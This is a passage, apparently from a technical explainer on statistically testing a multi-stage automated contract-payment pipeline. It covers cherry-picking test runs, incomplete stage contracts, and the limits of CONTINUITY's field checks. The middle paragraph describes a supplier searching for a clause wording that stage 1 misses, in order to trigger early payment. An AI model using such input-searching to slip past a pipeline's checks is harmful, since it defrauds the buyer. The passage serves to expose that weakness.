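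Repeating the tests until the result looks good also invalidates the limit. A stage with a failure rate of 1.45% has about a 1.25% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If a team runs 20 such sets and reports only the best one, the chance that it can report a set with no failures is about 22%. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a method that lets teams check the results after every test and stop when they choose. In simulations where the system did not qualify for a certificate, the method issued one in fewer than 5% of cases, as intended.

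None of this protects against someone who chooses the inputs. A supplier who wants early payment could try different wordings of the inspection clause until stage 1 misses one, then use that wording in every contract. Stage 1 might fail nearly every time on this wording, even if it rarely failed in the tests. CONTINUITY's checks apply to every run and don't depend on how common an input is, but they cover only the fields that someone has chosen to protect.

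Testing each stage more times doesn't help if the stage contracts omit an important requirement. Under the weaker contracts, every stage in the €48,000 run would pass. With 300 passes per stage, the buyer could correctly report an upper limit of 5.8% on the chance of a wrong supplier or amount and still not know how likely premature payments are. End-to-end tests could reveal the omission if the person scoring them reads the supplier contracts and at least some of those contracts have open conditions.
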